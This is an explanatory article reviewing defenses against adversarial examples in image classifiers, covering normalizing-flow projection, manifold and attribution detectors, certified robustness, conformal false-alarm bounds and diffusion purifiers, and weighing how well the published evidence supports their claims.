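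Schönlieb and Iske (2026) proved in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that smooth, reversible functions with finite Lipschitz constants can turn one Gaussian into an arbitrarily close approximation of any probability density, provided the constants may grow as the approximation improves. Their result covers the data in Theorem 2 whenever the noise is the same Gaussian everywhere, as it was in Jang's experiments. Starting from a single Gaussian therefore doesn't prevent a close approximation in principle, and the bridges appear because a trained network stretches the Gaussian only a limited amount.

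### Moons, spirals and circles

Jang and colleagues tested INC on three artificial datasets in the plane: two-moons (two interlocking half-circles), three spiral arms, and the two circles. For training, they drew 1,000 points from each class's manifold and added the noise.

The researchers compared two kinds of Real NVP model. The class-ignorant model had one fewer latent Gaussian than there were classes and learned from all the data together. The class-aware model had one Gaussian per class and learned to turn each Gaussian into its own class, which requires labeled training data. In plots of the superlevel sets at a threshold of 0.01, the class-ignorant models joined separate classes, while the class-aware models generally kept them apart. The plots are good evidence about how these networks behave after ordinary training, even though the theorem they were meant to verify is wrong.

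INC failed with the class-ignorant model in two ways. Sometimes the random starting point lay on the wrong moon, and the search moved along that moon to a local optimum. In other cases the search moved onto the bridge between the moons and ended off the manifold. Only the second failure comes directly from the bridge, since a poor starting point could cause the first even if the model had separated the moons perfectly.

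To measure the effect, the researchers took 100 points from each manifold and moved each one by 0.2 in both directions at right angles to the manifold. They recorded the distance between INC's output and the original point. The table shows the average of this distance, called the projection error.

| Dataset | Class-ignorant INC | Class-aware INC | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 | 23% |
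| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 | 29% |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 | 26% |

The paper gives the remaining error as 30%, so it slightly understates the improvement. The class-aware errors on two-moons were also uneven. Their standard deviation was 0.208, larger than their average, so some inputs ended up much further away than the average.

Without INC, an input would have an error of 0.2, assuming that the researchers measured the perturbation and the errors on the same scale. They rescaled the data before training and don't say which scale they used for the errors. On that assumption, class-ignorant INC was three to eight times worse than doing nothing. Class-aware INC was a little better than doing nothing on two-moons and circles, but more than twice as bad on spirals.

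It's unclear from the comparison how much of the gain comes from topology, because class-aware INC also starts one search from each Gaussian, uses a separate penalty to keep each search near its own class, and picks the result closest to the input. Those changes directly address the bad starting points. A fairer test would give the class-ignorant model the same number of starts.

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues deliberately overfitted a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, so that its decision boundaries ran too close to the data. They then put different versions of INC in front of it and colored a grid of 90,000 points by the resulting label. With equal numbers of starts, class-aware INC still gave boundaries closer to those from an ideal INC with direct access to the true manifolds. This is better evidence that the bridges themselves do harm, but the researchers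 presented only pictures, not accuracy figures.

None of these tests used images or an adaptive attacker. The perturbed points in the error table weren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the researchers moved them by a fixed amount without trying to fool a classifier. An attacker who knew about INC could search for inputs that lead it onto a bridge or to the wrong class. *MAD-VAE* (2020), which presents a defense for images, borrows some methods from an October 2019 version of Jang's paper and notes that the paper had since changed drastically.

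### Knowing the number of pieces is not enough

Class-aware training can still leave a bridge between classes. In the two-moons experiment, the researchers first placed the two latent Gaussians one above the other, matching the upper and lower moons. When they placed them side by side instead, the trained model joined the moons again. They explained this by treating a reversible model as a continuous flow that carries latent points to the data. The upper Gaussian can move straight to the upper moon, but the left and right Gaussians have to move around the interlocked tips without tangling. A designer would therefore need to know roughly how the classes are arranged, which is easy to see in two dimensions but very hard to see in the space of image pixels.

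In the circles experiment, the class-aware model had the right number of pieces, but they weren't closed loops. Jang and colleagues explained this with a further theorem, arguing that no superlevel set of a Gaussian mixture has a loop and that a reversible G can't create one. The proof again ignores the Jacobian factor, and its premise can fail for three or more Gaussians. For example, if three Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 3 from the center, the density halfway along each side is about twice the density at the center, so a threshold between the two gives a ring. The premise does hold for the one or two round Gaussians in the circles experiment, and the missing loops there are another sign of how little the trained network stretched space.

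*Implications of data topology for deep generative models* (2024) reports tests on image datasets whose overall shape the researchers knew. One dataset contained 10,000 pictures of an ellipse that could rotate on its own axis and move around a ring. Both motions return to their starting point, so the pictures form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates data from a Gaussian latent space, sometimes produced pictures in which the ellipse had lost its shape. When the researchers projected the samples into fewer dimensions, some lay in the middle of the torus, where there are no real data.

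A diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, did much better. The researchers compared the models using persistent homology, a method that grows a ball around every sample and records which loops and cavities last as the balls merge. The diffusion model's samples had both loops of the torus and its cavity, while the VAE's clearly had only one loop. Salmona and colleagues had found that diffusion models could fit separate clusters while keeping the Lipschitz constant of the trained network relatively small. The steps together can stretch space far more than any single step.

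A general measure of quality can miss this kind of error. On the ellipse images, the VAE was closer to the real data than the diffusion model by the Wasserstein distance (2.26 against 2.65), which measures how far samples must move to turn one collection into another. A defender who chose a model for INC by that score would have picked the VAE, even though it put samples in the hole. But the diffusion model has no low-dimensional latent space, so a defender can't simply substitute it for the VAE in INC's search.

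A more recent approach, *PFlow-T* (Khilar, 2026), builds topology into the generative process. It replaces the usual random noise with a process that removes holes from an image in order of their persistence, then trains a network to reverse it. When prompted for digits with a topology that contradicted their usual form, the model succeeded in 92.0% of cases, compared with 9.7% for a baseline. PFlow-T therefore controls holes within a digit much better than the baseline, but the bridges that mislead INC run between classes.

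## How much the defenses guarantee

How much protection the detectors and INC offer depends on which of four claims their evidence supports:

1. The defense stops a list of known attacks. The 2018 manifold detector, masking and ABC all have evidence of this kind.
2. The defense stops an adaptive attacker. Neither the two attribution papers nor the ICLR 2020 paper includes such a test.
3. A certificate covers the model. The four papers offer none, but the verifier Sherlock can produce one.
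4. A statistical bound limits the false alarms. Jha helped develop a detector with such a bound in 2022.

The first claim can fail after a small change to the list. In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) compared their detector with several older ones on CIFAR-10. One older detector combined Feinman's density measure with a measure of the network's uncertainty and was trained on FGSM examples. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 86 on FGSM examples made against one network. It scored only 3 on examples from an attack that repeats the FGSM step, which means it ranked nearly all of them as more ordinary than the real photographs.

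### What Jha and his co-authors claim

In 2018, Jha and colleagues wrote that the succession of new attacks "raises doubts about a foolproof approach" to making models robust, and so turned to detection. In a workshop paper, they said that masking "will not create a fool-proof defense" and acknowledged research showing that an attacker can change an image's attributions without changing its label. They argued that a successful attack on their system must fool both the classifier and the attribution test, and that existing attacks could not do this. But those attacks were not designed to fool the attribution test, so their failure is only weak evidence that the system would withstand an attack that was.

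The NeurIPS paper makes a similar case for ABC. Jha and colleagues granted that attacks on confidence scores were possible but held that attacking the model and the score together is harder than attacking the model alone. It can't be easier, because every input that fools both also fools the model, but they didn't measure how much harder it is. Yet in the same paragraph they called their method "robust to adversarial attacks", which claims more than their experiments showed.

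In the published reviews of Jha and colleagues' paper, the reviewer who doubted that ImageNet attributions are concentrated also warned that an attacker who took the attribution map into account could get high confidence scores for adversarial examples. The reviewer added that published methods already provided what such an attacker would need.

Jha's later statements are no more optimistic about the underlying problem. A 2021 book chapter by Jha and three co-authors describes deep learning methods as "extremely fragile and susceptible to adversarial attacks". In his 2022 slides, Jha asked how any learned monitor differs from the component it guards if both have the same sensors and the same kind of model. ABC is an extreme case because it gets all its evidence from the network it is checking.

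### Are adversarial examples off the manifold?

The argument for the manifold detector assumes that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, that attackers don't try to evade the distance test, and that detecting an attack is easier than resisting it.

The 2018 experiments supported the first premise. In slides from 2019, Jha added results for FGSM on MNIST and CIFAR, and gave a formula for the distance:

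$$d(x) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x_i \in X} k(x_i, x)$$

X is the set of training data, and k is either a Gaussian kernel, which is large when two points are close, or a plain distance. With the Gaussian, d estimates density, so a low value is suspicious. With a plain distance, d is the average distance to all the training data, which can be misleading. In the two-circles example, the center of the circles is half a unit from the nearest data, but its average distance to the data is 0.75, compared with about 1.17 for a genuine point on the outer circle. The test would therefore flag the genuine point instead of the center.

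In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele supported the premise with distance measurements on letters, characters and clothing, but they also found exceptions. When they searched along an estimated manifold instead of through the whole input space, they found images that the classifier got wrong. Even a perfect test of distance from the manifold would miss these images. They regarded them as ordinary generalization errors, which became rarer with more training data.

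*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel, proposes a reason why most attacks leave the manifold. On their account, training first brings the decision boundary close to the manifold of images, then makes shallow dimples in it so that each training image falls on the correct side. Every image is then a short distance from the boundary, in a direction roughly perpendicular to the manifold. When they restricted an attack to directions along the manifold, it had to change the image much more.

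The two accounts are compatible because the easiest attacks leave the manifold, while harder ones can stay on it. The first premise therefore describes what an attacker does when there is no penalty for leaving the manifold. A detector that measures distance from the manifold adds a penalty, which gives the attacker a reason to behave differently.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested the second premise a year before the MILCOM paper. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they designed attacks tailored to each of ten published detectors, including Feinman's density test, and defeated all ten. They concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not, because an attacker could avoid them. The kernel formula in Jha's slides belongs to the same family as Feinman's, though the 2017 result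 doesn't prove that Jha's detector would fail too.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that had no certificates. Seven seemed strong largely because they made gradients hard to compute or use, which hampers the usual attacks without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Jha and colleagues cited this work in 2018 as showing that several defenses could be bypassed, but did not discuss what it implied for their own detector.

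Defense-GAN survived in part. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified digits that its generative model could produce. A perfect projection would return these digits unchanged, but Defense-GAN's imperfect projection often moved them, so in practice a separate attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Such on-manifold errors are a harder problem for INC than the bridges between classes, because they would remain even if the generative model had exactly the right topology.

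### Is detection easier?

Florian Tramèr tested the third premise with a proof, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Suppose that a classifier with a detector handles an image x well in the following sense. It labels x correctly without flagging it, and for every altered version within a distance ε, it either gives the correct label or raises a flag. Tramèr built from it a second classifier that never flags anything. Given an input x̂, the new classifier works in two steps:

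1. Search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector doesn't flag.
2. Return the original classifier's label for that point.

If an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get x̂, the search will always find an unflagged point, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector doesn't flag it. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since the detector hasn't flagged that point, its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust to any change of up to ε/2.

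Nobody could run this classifier on real images, because the search covers a region with thousands of dimensions. Detection may still be easier in that it needs less computation. But the proof is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector withstood all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a classifier robust to 4/255 would exist for the same images. Tramèr applied this check to published detectors and found that most of their reported results would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. It's more likely that the detectors were tested against weak attacks.

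The proof covers only images that the detector does not flag when they are unaltered. At the 0.4% setting, masking leaves only 67% of ordinary ImageNet photographs unflagged, so the implied classifier would be robust on at most 67% of them, even if masking caught every possible attack.

### Certificates and what they cover

Sherlock offers a different kind of assurance, which Susmit Jha presented in his 2019 slides as a contract: if each input stays within a stated range, the network's output stays within another. Souradeep Dutta, Jha, Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Ashish Tiwari described Sherlock's method in 2018.

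The method uses the fact that each neuron in these networks either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. As long as the same neurons are active, the output is a linear function of the input. To find the highest possible output, Sherlock does the following:

1. Within the current linear region, move to the point with the highest output.
2. Use the gradient to cross into a neighboring region, and continue while the output rises.
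3. When the search gets stuck, run a mixed-integer linear program, a slower method that checks all regions, to look for any higher output.
4. If the program finds one, resume the local search there. If it finds none, the current value is the maximum.

The local search takes little computation, so the slow program runs only a few times. To certify an image classifier this way, a user would let each pixel vary within ε of its value in a particular image, then prove that the correct label's score stays above that of every other label. Jha's slides instead show Sherlock checking neural networks that control physical systems, where a safe range for the output is easier to state.

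A contract doesn't cover inputs outside its ranges, and the proof doesn't show that the contract specifies the right property. Nobody can define the set of pixel values that show a boat the way an engineer can define the safe steering angles for a car.

Jha also has a theorem for his later networks, which have built-in random noise. According to his 2022 slides, a small perturbation changes the output by at most a constant times a power of the perturbation's size divided by the noise level, so more noise gives smoother behavior. To certify a particular image, someone would have to calculate the constants for the trained network and show that the change is too small to alter the label.

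Randomized smoothing is closer to a working certificate for images, and it resembles ABC. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of noisy copies would get that label, with p above one half, no change with a straight-line length below

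$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, R is about 0.58. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, so this certificate would not cover it.

Like smoothing, ABC counts how many altered copies keep their label, but smoothing's proof doesn't apply to it. Smoothing adds the same kind of noise to every image, so the noisy copies of two similar images overlap by a known amount. ABC uses the input's own attributions to choose its changes, and an attacker can influence those attributions, so a high score is not a certificate of robustness.

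### A bound on false alarms

iDECODe is a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that don't come from the distribution the model learned from. Adversarial examples are one of its test cases. In their main image experiments, Kaur and colleagues trained a network to recognize how someone had rotated, scaled or distorted an ordinary image. The network should do worse on unfamiliar images, so the detector applies five random transformations to each input and adds up the network's errors. The total is the input's score.

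The bound comes from conformal prediction, a general method for comparing a new case with known ones. The defender sets aside k ordinary images, called the calibration set, and computes a score s for each. A new input x then gets the value

$$p(x) = \frac{\#\{j : s_j \ge s(x)\} + 1}{k + 1}$$

where the count is the number of calibration images that score at least as high as x. The detector flags x if p(x) is below a chosen limit q. If x comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1 scores, so the probability of a false alarm is at most q. With 1,000 calibration images and q at 0.05, the detector flags x when at most 49 of them score as high, which happens to an ordinary input with probability 50/1,001.

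In slides from 2022, Jha introduces iDECODe under a heading about guarantees on detection and criticizes earlier methods for having none. But iDECODe's guarantee only limits false alarms, and a detector that ignored its input and flagged 5% of images at random would satisfy the same bound. At a setting that flagged 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, iDECODe detected 99.97% of images from Places365, a collection of scenes, but only 48.7% of those from CIFAR-100, which look much more like CIFAR-10.

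The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and it assumes that ordinary inputs keep coming from the same distribution. If fog or a new camera changes the images, the detector may flag far more of them than the chosen share. Attacks don't invalidate the bound, because it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch them.

iDECODe scored between 95.0 and 96.6 against adversarial examples, on the same scale as the older detectors. Kaur and colleagues made these examples with four standard attacks aimed at two classifiers, not at the detector's own network. The scores are good evidence for the first of the four claims but provide no evidence for the second.

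The conformal step works with almost any score, so a defender with some held-out data could give the 2018 distance test or ABC the same bound. The bound wouldn't make either score better at separating attacks from ordinary inputs.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

The most studied successors to INC use diffusion models. A diffusion purifier adds enough noise to the input to mask a small perturbation, then removes the noise in many steps and classifies the result. DiffPure, introduced in 2022, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each value by up to 8/255.

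That figure depended on approximate gradients, because computing exact ones through so many steps takes a lot of memory. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report that it fell in later tests. One group using full gradients found 46.84%, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved memory by recomputing the intermediate steps, and measured 42.75% and 35.29% for two versions of the purifier. A related energy-based purifier kept only 6.08%.

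| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Full gradients | 45.83% to 46.84% |
| Exact gradients, while the defender averaged 50 purifications | 35.29% and 42.75% |
| Gradients and the defender's random numbers | 16.8% and 23.7% |

The tests used different implementations, so gaps of a few points mean little. The 16.8% in the last row also comes from a different kind of test, which *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced and in which the attacker knows the noise that the purifier will add. In their own version, Liu and Wei found that accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They treat the lower figure as the purifier's real robustness and attribute the difference to randomness hiding the best direction of attack.

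A real attacker usually wouldn't know the random numbers, so 23.7% may be too pessimistic for a single attempt, but the attacker may be able to try again. If the random noise defeats the attack 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) criticizes earlier tests for checking only one random purification per image. Averaging many purifications, as Du and colleagues did, removes most of this risk but takes more computation.

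These studies also suggest that purification does not return an attacked image to its original. Liu and Wei found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images increased their average distance from the originals from 1.08 to 3.64. With the noise held fixed, however, the purifier shrank a neighborhood of similar images to about a quarter of its radius. Fewer of them then crossed a decision boundary, which explains the protection that remains. The purifier mostly shrank off-manifold changes and largely preserved on-manifold ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations and rarely restore the original response.

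Papers on new purifiers continue to report better results. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% under an attack for which the previous best was 39.16%. That attack has access to the random numbers but uses an approximate gradient, computed as if the purifier left images unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities*, this approximation works well against simple filters but poorly against diffusion purifiers, which substantially alter even clean images. A test with exact gradients would show how much of the improvement is real.

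Even exact gradients don't guarantee a thorough test. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies purifiers for the web pages that AI agents read. Extending the attack to 180 iterations lowered one purifier's accuracy on 20 shopping pages by another 15 points. Results also depend on how much the attack is allowed to change the input. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two diffusion purifiers under DiffBreak's attack, which aims to keep the picture looking similar but has no fixed limit per pixel. TARO's own purifier was more accurate under that attack, but its designers ran the test.

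A diffusion model can also help certify robustness. Liu and Wei cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who used one to clean the noisy copies in randomized smoothing and obtained useful certified bounds. The proof holds for any denoiser, whether or not it moves images towards the data manifold. With a better denoiser, more of the noisy copies keep the right label, which makes the certified radius larger.
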